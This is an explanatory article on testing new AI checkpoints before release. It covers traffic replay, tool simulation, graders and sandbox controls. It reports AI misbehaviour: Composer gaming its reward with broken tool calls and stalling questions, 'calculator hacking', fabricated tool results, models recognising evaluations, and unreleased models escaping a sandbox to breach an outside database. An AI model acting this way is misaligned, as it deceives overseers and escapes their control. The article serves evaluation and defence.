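# Testing new AI model checkpoints in a sandbox before release: traffic replay, anomaly signals and costs

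## What is staged deployment of a model checkpoint, and why not release directly?

In a staged deployment, a developer releases a new version of an AI model in steps. At each step, the developer widens the model's access to people or computer systems, then decides whether to proceed, pause or withdraw the model. In a direct deployment, the developer sends the new version to every user once it has passed a fixed set of tests. One reason to stage the release of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is that a new version can behave worse than the old one in ways that fixed tests miss.

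A language model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights from some point in training that can be run as a model. A training run yields many checkpoints, which engineers use to resume after a hardware failure and testers use to follow how the model changes. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, evaluates several such "snapshots" and the trend across them, as well as the versions it might release, according to its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's published account of a model's testing). It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which it uses in assessing catastrophic risks.

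Developers also keep training models after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model launched in ChatGPT. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor uses users' reactions to produce a new checkpoint of its Composer model as often as every five hours. Each time, the developer must compare a candidate (the new checkpoint it is considering for release) with a baseline (the model already in service).

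### Why a retrained model can surprise its developer

Much of this retraining uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The reward only approximates what the developer wants, and training strengthens any behavior that raises the score.

Cursor's model, Composer, provides two clear examples. Composer is an agent, meaning it acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, query a service or use an API (a programming interface to other software). Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures no longer lowered its reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because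 it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the second behavior through monitoring and changed the reward before the rate of editing collapsed.

Some side effects are harmless but just as hard to foresee. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the growing use of goblin metaphors by the company's models partly to rewards used in training an optional "Nerdy" personality. No failing test had revealed the change. Developers also often test many small training adjustments separately and then merge them into one candidate, and the combination can have side effects of its own. OpenAI did this for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and its early assessment was that changes that each looked beneficial may together have made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. A developer therefore has to test the merged checkpoint as well as the separate adjustments.

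### What there is to compare

The evidence from a test includes both the text of an agent's answer and its trajectory, the full sequence of its reasoning, tool calls and results on one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. For example, a booking agent may tell the customer that a flight is booked when the airline's database contains no reservation. Trajectories also matter for safety, because a series of individually acceptable steps can add up to something that nobody would have approved.

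Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of trajectories, so developers use graders. A grader here is a model with fixed instructions that labels whether a response shows a given misbehaviour. (Anthropic also uses the word for scoring by ordinary code or by people.) The instructions must be the same for the candidate and the baseline, or a difference in the labels may come from the grader. Because a model's outputs vary between runs, the comparison needs many pairs of answers.

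Developers with access to the weights can also record activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text. These sometimes contain information that is missing from the model's written reasoning.

### One checkpoint, stage by stage

No standard procedure exists. The order of stages below combines the published accounts of several developers, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, with general guidance for engineers. Individual developers skip, merge or reorder stages.

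Suppose a company's assistant writes 10 million responses a day, and its new candidate has a flaw nobody knows about. Once in every 10,000 responses, the candidate tells the user it has checked a file it never opened. For simplicity, assume this rate is the same everywhere.

The company first runs the candidate on fixed tests, a stored collection of tasks with set criteria for success, so its mistakes reach no users. The company learns whether the candidate can still do what the baseline could, and how it handles the harmful requests that the test writers thought of. If the collection holds 2,000 prompts, the flaw has about an 18% chance of appearing even once.

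Next, the company replays recorded real conversations in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a model's actions can reach. The candidate writes its own next response in each conversation. The original users never see these responses, so a mistake harms nobody as long as the sandbox holds. Isolation is essential for agents. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an unreleased model with access to live systems could leak information or do damage during the evaluation, which is the harm the evaluation should forecast. Across 100,000 replayed conversations, the company can expect about ten instances of the flaw, but it still won't know how users would have replied to the new responses.

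In limited internal use, a small group of employees works with the candidate under monitoring. At this stage, its mistakes can harm the staff, the company's systems, and sometimes outsiders. The company learns how the candidate handles long tasks with real tools, which are hard to imitate in a test. If 200 employees each receive 50 responses a day, a flaw that affects one in 10,000 responses will appear about once a day, and a person or an automated monitor has to notice it.

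In shadow deployment, the company's servers copy live requests to the candidate while users still receive the baseline's answers, so engineers can compare both models' responses to the same request. Users see none of the candidate's mistakes, but engineers still have to isolate its tool calls, or a customer's order might go through twice. MLOps Community, a site for machine-learning engineers, describes using this technique to test a new prompt. There is less evidence that leading developers use it for new checkpoints, and OpenAI did not list it among its review stages in 2025.

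A canary release serves the candidate to a small share of real users, which MLOps Community puts at 1–5%. At 1%, about ten flawed answers a day reach customers, but the company sees for the first time how people respond. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. These signals measure what users like, which may differ from what is good for them. For example, the small group that tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update seemed to like it.

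Full release exposes all users to the checkpoint, and the flaw now produces 1,000 false statements a day. Full release also provides enough traffic to reveal very rare problems and check earlier forecasts. The developer can still withdraw the checkpoint, but doing so takes time. OpenAI finished rolling out its April 2025 update on a Friday, had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

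Direct deployment gives a checkpoint a full release as soon as it passes the fixed tests. In the imaginary case, the tests would miss the flaw about four times in five, and it would then appear in 1,000 answers on the first day. The argument for direct deployment is speed. Cursor comes close to it with a five-hour cycle, releasing a new checkpoint once evaluation suites show no significant regression. Jackson and colleagues argue that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it, and that real users expose a model's tricks that a simulated benchmark would reward. This argument is reasonable for a coding assistant whose user looks at each edit soon after it appears. It is weaker for agents that work unattended for hours, and Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as tasks grow longer.

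### Internal use is already a deployment

Use by employees has real consequences, because an employee's coding agent works on actual tasks and may have access to source code, passwords and expensive computing jobs. Before 2026, Anthropic allowed internal use once a snapshot looked ready on the evaluations run during training. For Claude Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review before the model could act as an agent in internal tools. The review was meant to guard against damage to the company's own infrastructure, and it included a replay of a week of real internal coding prompts. Anthropic later described the review as a coarse check, and the most worrying behaviours emerged only in the monitored use that followed.

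Unreleased models can also harm people outside the company that built them. Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that unreleased OpenAI models left their isolated environment during a hacking test and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such events to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not on board.

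Transformer describes two further dangers. First, employees with access to versions that lack safeguards could misuse them or steal the weights. Second, models now write much of the code that developers use to build and monitor the next generation, so a faulty model could distort the research on its successor in ways that are hard to spot. By June 2026, over 80% of Anthropic's internal code was written by Claude.

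Some US state laws now address the risks of internal use, but they require little of developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safety practices themselves. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but Transformer notes that the auditors will check whether a company follows its own plan, not whether the plan is good.

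A company can nonetheless halt deployment at this stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after the model took unwanted actions, wrote new evaluations based on those actions, and later restored limited access.

### Three kinds of fault

A candidate that looks worse than the baseline may have one of three quite different problems.

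The simplest is a change in how often a known misbehaviour occurs. The developer already has a name and a grader for it, and only has to check whether it has become more or less common. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories this way, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. The imaginary candidate's flaw would be of this kind.

A new kind of misbehaviour is harder to find because no grader exists for it. For example, GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a web search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". To find something like this, the developer has to audit responses without a fixed list of things to look for. Once auditors have described the behaviour, they can write a grader to check every later candidate for it.

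The third problem lies outside the weights. Serving a model involves routing requests to machines, choosing each word from the probabilities the network computes, and adding standing instructions to each conversation. An error in any of these can make an unchanged model look worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes weeks of complaints about Claude to three infrastructure bugs, one of which sent requests to the wrong type of server. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) attributes later complaints to changes in the product around the model, including a lower default for how long the model reasons.

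The distinction determines the fix, since retraining will not correct a misrouted request. A sandbox that replays traffic on different serving software from the live product can also miss a fault in the live system or introduce a new one. Williams and colleagues suspect that such a mismatch caused much of the error in their forecasts.

### Why fixed tests leave gaps

Fixed tests work best on known misbehaviours, and even there they have limits. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives three reasons for supplementing fixed tests with traffic replay.

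One limitation of hand-written evaluations is narrow coverage, because somebody has to think of each harm and write a test for it. In April 2025, OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked it. With traffic replay, a developer can widen coverage by running more conversations, which takes computing power instead of time spent writing tests.

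Test prompts are also unrepresentative. Writers choose them because they are difficult or likely to provoke a failure, so a 5% failure rate on the test is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Even prompts that imitate ordinary use can differ greatly from it. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a developer that screens customer-service agents with simulated customers instead of replayed conversations. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89.0% of the developer's real conversations, but in only 22.4% of the simulated ones. The simulation still correctly identified the best and worst of four versions of an agent, though it reversed the order of the middle two. Unrepresentative prompts can therefore help rank candidates even when they are a poor guide to how often something will go wrong.

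The remaining weakness is evaluation awareness, meaning that models recognise tests as tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass and then misbehave after release. Williams and colleagues showed complete trajectories to separate runs of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. The model labelled 98.9–100% of trajectories from every group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for replayed conversations, practically the same as for real ones.

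Those numbers measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked. Unprompted awareness is less common. In alignment tests, which look for deception and similar conduct, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2–26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in production. Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite.

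Replay does not replace fixed tests. OpenAI says many of its own fixed tests already draw on production traffic and so avoid the recognition problem. More importantly, replay finds only behavior that happens often enough to appear in the sample. In OpenAI's experiments, the limit was about one in 200,000 messages. Developers still have to write prompts that try to provoke rarer but more dangerous failures.

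## How is real traffic replayed through a new checkpoint?

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT for help with a tax form, got an answer, asked a follow-up question and got a second answer. To replay the conversation, the developer deletes the second answer, gives the candidate everything before it, and sees what it writes instead. OpenAI calls the full procedure deployment simulation, which also includes grading the responses and checking the forecasts after release.

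The method goes back at least to December 2025, when Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll published *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* on OpenAI's alignment research blog. Three months later, OpenAI piloted it in a release. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the company replayed GPT-5.2 conversations through the new model, mainly to look for large regressions that would need further investigation. In April, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still described the pipeline as experimental. Williams and colleagues published the full account in June, setting out five steps and reusing the December post's categories of misaligned behaviour with slight changes.

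### The five steps

First, the developer draws prefixes from recent conversations with the baseline. Williams and colleagues picked user messages uniformly at random from all the eligible ones and cut off each conversation after the chosen message. Unlike a collection of difficult prompts, a uniform sample roughly matches the mix of eligible messages. If one message in 500 asks for medical advice, about one prefix in 500 will too, so the failure rate in the sample can estimate the failure rate in use.

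Sampling by message makes a conversation with 30 user messages 30 times as likely to supply a prefix as a conversation with one, which is the right weighting for a rate per response. If a developer instead sampled whole conversations and regenerated only the last answer in each, the results would mostly show how the model responds at the end of conversations.

Second, the candidate generates the next response to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the live product. This is hardest when the response depends on the outside world. For example, a web search run in March will not return the same results as it did in December. For coding agents, OpenAI uses a second model to simulate the tools' replies.

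Third, the developer runs an automated audit of the new responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet named. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a related search of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Reasoning models picked out conversations in which the user's mood worsened, judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong, and grouped similar cases. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. An audit of replayed responses can't use the user's mood this way, because no user reacts to the new responses.

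An audit can also raise false alarms or report a known problem as new, so Williams and colleagues planned an independent check of each suspected new behaviour in the GPT-5.4 study. The check would use a rubric fixed in advance to decide whether the behaviour was new or belonged to a category they already tracked.

Fourth, the developer adds any important new behaviours to the list, writes a grader for each, and freezes the graders. The share of responses a grader flags becomes the forecast for that behaviour, which the developer can use when deciding whether to release the candidate. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader, set to reason at length. It labelled only the final response in each conversation, so a false statement the baseline had made earlier in the prefix did not count against the candidate.

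Fifth, after any release, the developer runs the same graders on the model's real traffic. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues used conversations from 7 to 21 days after launch. They checked whether the list had missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each known kind had risen or fallen as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the real ones.

The fifth step works only if the developer doesn't change how it measures in the meantime, which is difficult when the method is new. By the time OpenAI released its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it had changed its pipeline too much to fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts it had published less than three months earlier. A developer can avoid this by keeping a copy of the old pipeline until it has checked the forecasts.

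### From counts to a rate

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for a simulation in which model X answers prefixes collected while model Y was in service. For example, "5.1 → 5" means that GPT-5.1 answers messages that users originally sent to GPT-5.

For a category of misbehaviour c, r_c(X → Y) is the share of responses in the simulation that show c. Without an arrow, r_c(X) is the share in X's actual deployment. The forecast treats the simulated rate as an estimate of the real one:

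r_c(X → Y) ≈ r_c(X)

Take the imaginary company whose candidate sometimes claims to have checked a file it never opened. Let X be the candidate, Y the baseline and c this false claim. The company replays 40,000 prefixes from Y's traffic through X, and the grader flags 5 responses:

r_c(X → Y) = 5 ÷ 40,000 = 0.000125, or 12.5 per 100,000 turns

The company also has the baseline generate new responses to the same 40,000 prefixes, and the grader flags 2 of them. So r_c(Y → Y) is 5 per 100,000, and the company forecasts that the false claim will become two and a half times as common. After release, the grader flags 10 of 100,000 real responses. The true rate, r_c(X), is therefore about 10 per 100,000, and the forecast rate was 1.25 times the true rate. With so few cases, chance alone could easily produce an error of that size.

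Replaying the baseline on its own traffic is worthwhile, even though the company already has the baseline's real answers, because the sandbox never matches the live product exactly. If both models run in the same sandbox, much of the resulting distortion should affect both rates and cancel out of the comparison. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 this way. The gap between r_c(Y → Y) and r_c(Y) is also useful. The model and the conversations are the same on both sides, so any difference beyond chance must come from the replay environment.

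If the grader flagged none of the 40,000 responses, the plain estimate would be zero. That would mean forecasting that the misbehaviour cannot happen, and it would make it impossible to express the forecast's error as a ratio. Williams and colleagues therefore use Jeffreys smoothing, which estimates the rate as (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1) for K flagged responses out of N. In the example, zero flags would give about 1.25 per 100,000, and 5 flags would give about 13.7 instead of 12.5.

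Published forecasts take the same form. OpenAI estimated that graders would find a breach of its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. For GPT-5.4, it had estimated that 99.9534% of responses would comply with the policy, which leaves about 47 breaches per 100,000. OpenAI changed its pipeline between the two estimates, so the difference can't be read as a fivefold improvement. Both estimates also exclude ChatGPT's safeguards around the model, which is why OpenAI expected users to encounter fewer breaches than it had forecast for GPT-5.4.

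### Why the candidate writes only one response

Once the candidate has responded, the rest of the recording is of little use, because the user's next message was a reply to the baseline. Suppose the baseline gave a recipe and the user then asked about the oven temperature. If the candidate asks about allergies before giving a recipe, the recorded question no longer makes sense. To continue the conversation, the developer would need another model to play the user, and any flaws in that imitation would affect the forecast.

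A replay that stops after one response misses some faults, as two of the conversations Sheahan describes show. In the first, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote one that removed entire rows. The request was ambiguous, and the mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and reported losing everything. In the second, ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer instead of doing the task. It did so for eight consecutive turns, and the user eventually told it to stop. A grader that saw only one of those messages would have little reason to flag it.

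Replay also can't show how the candidate would have shaped the conversation up to that point, because every earlier answer in the prefix came from the baseline. If the chosen message is the user's twentieth, the candidate inherits 19 answers that it might never have given. A candidate that gradually makes users dependent on it can't do so in replay, and one that would have calmed an argument at the start still has to respond to the argument at its height. The prefixes would also be different in a real deployment, since people who get better answers ask different follow-up questions or stop sooner.

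Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss how users and models adapt to each other. They report in one sentence, without figures, that simulating several turns in preliminary experiments did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This result is a good reason to prefer the cheaper single-turn method for faults that show up within one response, as most of their categories do, but it is weak evidence about harms that build up slowly.

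OpenAI tests for some of those harms separately. For GPT-5.4, it used simulated users to hold long conversations with the model about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and it graded every response, not only the last. It was still running these tests in September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Because the simulated users are deliberately adversarial, the results cannot show how often a problem would occur in ordinary use.

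### Whose conversations, and which misbehaviours

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, all of them "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer.

| Model in service | Dates of the sampled conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
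| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour they tracked, 11 concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment, praise for extremist causes, unsafe help with self-harm, and encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern honesty and effort. The model may falsely claim to be working in the background, invent the results of a tool, or claim first-hand experience of the physical world. "Confirmation hacking" means asking needless questions instead of doing the task, much as Cursor's Composer learned to do. One category counts how often the model mentions in its written reasoning that it is in an evaluation. The automated audit was narrower than this list because it covered only new kinds of misaligned behaviour, not new kinds of harmful content.

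Privacy rules limit what a developer can replay. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from people whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out Temporary Chats, conversations by OpenAI's own employees, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex, though they used employees' Codex sessions in a separate experiment on agents. They dropped conversations with file attachments for technical reasons. OpenAI's replay for GPT-5.6 likewise excluded multimodal conversations, which involve more than text.

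As Williams and colleagues point out, their rates best describe the traffic that remains. The missing traffic is unlikely to resemble it. People who refuse to share their data may well discuss more sensitive matters, and businesses that use the API often connect the model to their own tools. A fault that appears only when the model reads an uploaded contract could not show up in this sample, however many conversations the developer replayed.

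Before the evaluations, OpenAI's software automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying details from the conversations, and the company published only aggregate results. Removing this information can distort the measurements. In its tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI saw an apparent rise in fabricated facts and suspected that de-identification was producing false positives. The company did not explain how, but a grader may have mistaken a true detail for a fabrication because the software had deleted its source from the conversation. OpenAI also thought the problem might affect GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently, in which case comparing simulations of the two models would not remove the distortion.

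### Old conversations or recent ones

A developer also has to decide how far back to sample. A long window covers more kinds of use and is less sensitive to the season, whereas two weeks in August would probably contain few homework questions. A short, recent window should be closer to what users will ask when the candidate is released.

Williams and colleagues chose long windows and later suspected that this was a mistake. In the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more during one model's time in service than they changed from one model to the next. Changing the model made more difference only in the categories with the biggest swings. If a rate can drift that far without a new model, prefixes several months old may give a poor forecast. Even the newest GPT-5.2 conversations in the study were 40 days older than the first GPT-5.4 conversations used to check the forecasts.

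This evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions and other settings during those months, which may have caused some of the drift. If so, using the current instructions in the sandbox would help more with that part of the drift than replaying newer conversations.

If a candidate has a new feature, such as a tool, users will make requests that appear nowhere in earlier traffic, even yesterday's. Major news events and new connections to outside services can also change the mix of conversations, and a change in privacy policy can alter which conversations the developer may replay.

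### Replay with public conversations

Nobody outside OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a public substitute. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators collected them by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website, and the users explicitly agreed to the release of their de-identified chats.

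The procedure for public conversations is almost the same. The evaluator samples conversations from WildChat, removes the last answer from each, and has the model under test write a new one. The sample must again be random, which rules out benchmarks that other researchers built by selecting difficult WildChat prompts. Sheahan and Carroll used about 100,000 conversations and five OpenAI models, so that they could compare the results with private data. Forecasts from the public conversations were less accurate than those from recent ChatGPT traffic, but still useful.

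AI companies generally do not show outside evaluators their models' raw written reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with only the tool calls and final responses visible. Without the reasoning, it is much harder to grade a category such as fabricated facts, because a grader cannot distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. OpenAI defines that category as presenting information as true after indicating in the reasoning that it is not. Outside evaluators also have no access to a model's real traffic after release, so they can complete the fifth step, checking the forecast, only if the developer publishes the actual rates.

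Public data allow comparisons between companies, which private traffic does not. Sheahan and Carroll gave the same 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers. They asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each response contained anything it considered misaligned, with a brief justification, and calculated a single overall rate for each model. They used this broad question instead of OpenAI's categories because companies differ on what content is acceptable. An OpenAI model might grade other OpenAI models leniently, so they repeated the grading with o3, an older reasoning model, and got almost the same ranking. This only partly addresses the concern, since o3 is also an OpenAI model.

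WildChat's age and content limit what an evaluator can learn from it. People who knew their chats would become public may have avoided sensitive subjects. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Few conversations involve the long, tool-heavy tasks that people now give to agents, and Sheahan and Carroll found the public data much less reliable for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to such tasks.

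## How can an agent's tool calls be replayed without touching live systems?

When a candidate answers an ordinary chat message, the prefix contains most of what it needs. An agent also depends on files, services and permissions outside the conversation, and these change. Suppose an employee asked a coding agent in March why a program kept crashing, and the agent read files, ran tests and looked up error reports on a company server. By May, when the developer replays the request, colleagues have fixed the bug, the server has deleted the reports, and the employee has moved to a team without access to the code. A candidate that ran the same commands in May would have no crash to investigate.

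Live access would also risk the damage the sandbox is meant to prevent. The developer could instead try to rebuild everything as it was in March, but Williams and colleagues note that this can be infeasible in practice. It would require old copies of every database, website and permission the candidate might use, including ones the baseline never used.

Stopping the replay at the candidate's first tool call would avoid both problems, but it would reveal little. An agent's turn, from the user's message to the final answer, can include hundreds of calls, many of which depend on the results of earlier ones. Some misbehaviour appears only after a tool returns a result. For instance, Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

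### A second model in place of the tools

Tool simulation lets the candidate continue its task without the real tools. When the candidate makes a call, the sandbox passes it to a second language model, the tool simulator, which writes the response the tool would have given. The candidate then uses that response to choose its next step. If it tries to delete a customer database, the simulator can return a message saying the deletion succeeded, which gives the developer a record of the attempt without affecting the real database.

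The method originated with ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan, Honghua Dong and colleagues described in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2024). In an invented scenario, the simulated replies only have to be plausible and consistent. Replaying recorded work is harder because the replies should also match the project as it was on the day of the recording.

Without further information, the simulator has to guess. When the candidate lists the files in a folder, the simulator may return plausible names, then give an inconsistent reply when the candidate opens one of the files. Such mistakes are more likely in long tasks. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of containing a noticeable mistake, a run of 200 calls would have an 87% chance of containing at least one.

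### Four aids for the simulator

OpenAI reduced the guesswork by giving its simulator four kinds of help.

One source for the simulator is the original trajectory, which shows what the tools returned to the baseline. If the candidate makes the same call, the simulator can return the same result, and for a similar call it can generate a plausible variation. It can also reproduce failures from the original run, such as a service that was briefly unavailable. If the simulated tools always worked, the test would leave out some of the situations in which models are most likely to misbehave.

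Williams and colleagues found the recording less useful when the candidate takes a very different path from the baseline, and those are often the runs a developer most wants to examine. Even an identical call may need a different response. If the baseline ran a test before fixing a bug and the candidate runs it after fixing the bug, the recorded failure is the wrong response.

A copy of the code solves that problem. Programmers save successive versions of a project as commits, so the developer can restore the version that existed when the employee made the request. OpenAI also restored untracked files, which are files in the project folder that aren't in the version history. The copy sits in a container, which runs software separately from the rest of the computer. The simulator can run the candidate's command there and return the actual result, including the effects of any edits the candidate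 has made.

Commands can be rerun on restored files only if they need no network access or other outside information, and only if the developer has kept enough data to restore the files. Williams and colleagues suggest that the same idea could work outside coding. For example, a developer testing a legal assistant could restore the folder of contracts it had been reading.

For other calls, the simulator can search a database of past tool calls and responses from other conversations. These examples show the usual layout, length and error messages of a tool's replies. They should help most with a company's internal tools, which may not be covered in a general language model's training data. However, an example from another project cannot supply the right facts for this one, and it may be misleading if the tool has changed since.

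Finally, the simulator can have read-only access to network services, so it can look up a web page or a bug report instead of inventing one. The results may have changed since the original request, though. Read-only access also can't show what a change would have done, so when the candidate tries to make one, the simulator has to generate a made-up confirmation and keep track of the supposed change for the rest of the run.

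### One command, from call to reply

In an invented example, an employee asked the baseline why the previous night's build, which turns source code into a program, had failed. The baseline requested the last 50 lines of the log from the company's build server, found a failed test and reported it. In the replay, the candidate requests the last 200 lines of the same log. Williams and colleagues do not specify an order for using the aids, so the following sequence is only one option.

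The sandbox intercepts the command and passes it to the simulator, which finds the baseline's similar request in the original trajectory. The recorded response to that request supplies the last 50 lines of the reply, but the simulator still needs the 150 lines before them.

Running the command in the container would not help, because the log was never part of the codebase. The code contains the names of the tests, so the simulator can at least avoid mentioning a test that doesn't exist. It then checks the build server through its read-only connection. If the server still has the log, the simulator copies the missing lines and the reply is accurate.

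If the server has deleted the log, the simulator has to write 150 lines, following the format of other build logs in the database. A mistake in those lines could mislead the candidate. For example, if the simulator invents a warning about a full disk, the candidate may spend its next 20 calls investigating it.

Suppose the candidate next edits the code and reruns the failed test. The container can actually run both steps. The candidate then sends the server a command to start a new build, although the employee only asked for an explanation. The simulator returns a message that the build has started, but nothing happens on the server. If the candidate later checks whether the build has finished, the simulator's response has to be consistent with that message. The monitors separately assess whether the unrequested build counts as misbehaviour.

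### Telling simulated runs from real ones

Williams and colleagues tested their simulator on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' Codex sessions, sampled uniformly from those for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. They chose internal traffic partly because employees use models before the public does, and partly because coding agents are a particularly hard case.

GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs. In the replay, GPT-5.5 was the agent and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. Another instance of GPT-5.4, the discriminator, received the shared prefix and the real and simulated versions of the final turn in random order, and had to choose the real one.

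The simulator's win rate is how often the discriminator chose the simulated version as the real one. It would be 0% with a perfect discriminator and about 50% with one that could find no difference and had to guess. The win rate was 11.6% without the aids and 49.5% with all four. Each aid the team tested appeared to help on its own and to add to the benefit of the others.

To make the test harder, Williams and colleagues used AI agents to revise the two models' instructions over eight rounds, alternately improving the simulator and the discriminator. The discriminator could also recognise a poor simulation, since it identified the real run 88.4% of the time in the test without aids.

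The discriminator's verdict still has limits. The discriminator was the same model as the simulator, so the two may have had the same blind spots, and a stronger model might detect more. The two versions of each turn also came from different agents, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so differences in how those agents work may have influenced the discriminator's choices, regardless of simulation quality.

A simulated tool reply can look realistic and still be wrong, for example by reporting that all 12 tests passed when three would have failed. A more useful test for forecasting is whether the agent misbehaves as often with simulated tools as with real ones. Williams and colleagues checked this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own internal traffic, and found rates of misbehaviour similar to those in real use. This is encouraging evidence for coding work at OpenAI, but weaker evidence for sessions whose files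 the company could not restore or for customers' agents that use quite different tools.

### What the sandbox must prevent

Two of the aids bring back some of the risk that simulation removes. The container runs commands written by the candidate, and the simulator can contact real services. The simulator needs its own limits because text it reads from the candidate could influence how it uses its access.

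On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It contains ten voluntary practices for controlling agents during training and testing ("super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing sandboxes for model tests.

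The agencies define an "SI control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The action can count even if it affects no outside party, so a candidate's escape from a replay sandbox could be an incident even if the developer caught it before it did any harm. The definition excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions, because the agencies treat those as instructed.

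The most basic requirement for a replay is that nothing in the sandbox can change a production system, meaning one that staff or customers use. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access their tasks require and using single-use infrastructure where possible. A developer can follow this advice by creating a new container for each trajectory and deleting it afterwards. This also stops files left over from one run from affecting the next and distorting the comparison between candidate and baseline.

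The services themselves should enforce read-only access, because telling the simulator to change nothing is not enough. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, similarly warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It covers tests of models' hacking abilities and their use in cyber defence, but the warning applies equally to replay.

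The candidate should also have no live credentials, such as working passwords or access keys. For agents that use real tools, the Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. Replay allows a stricter rule because the candidate can use a fake key and the simulator can respond as if it worked.

Programmers often keep passwords in untracked files, so the developer should replace any in the restored codebase with fakes in the same format before the run begins. If the simulator needs a real key for read-only access, that key should stay outside the container.

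Network access needs similar limits. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict allowlist where possible, which permits connections only to named destinations. Any traffic an agent needs should pass through a monitored gateway. Even a request that only reads a web page can leak information, since its text may contain something confidential. The agencies advise particular attention to routes an agent could use to copy model weights or run a model without monitoring. They also recommend restricting communication between agents to intended channels, which matters when a developer runs thousands of replays at once.

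Blocking a connection can make an ordinary sandbox less realistic, because the candidate may see an error that would not occur in normal use. A tool simulator can return a believable reply instead. The agencies' advice to tell agents about the limits of their task is harder to follow in a replay, because adding instructions changes the recorded conversation and may reveal the test. A developer can instead leave the original instructions unchanged and enforce the limits from outside.

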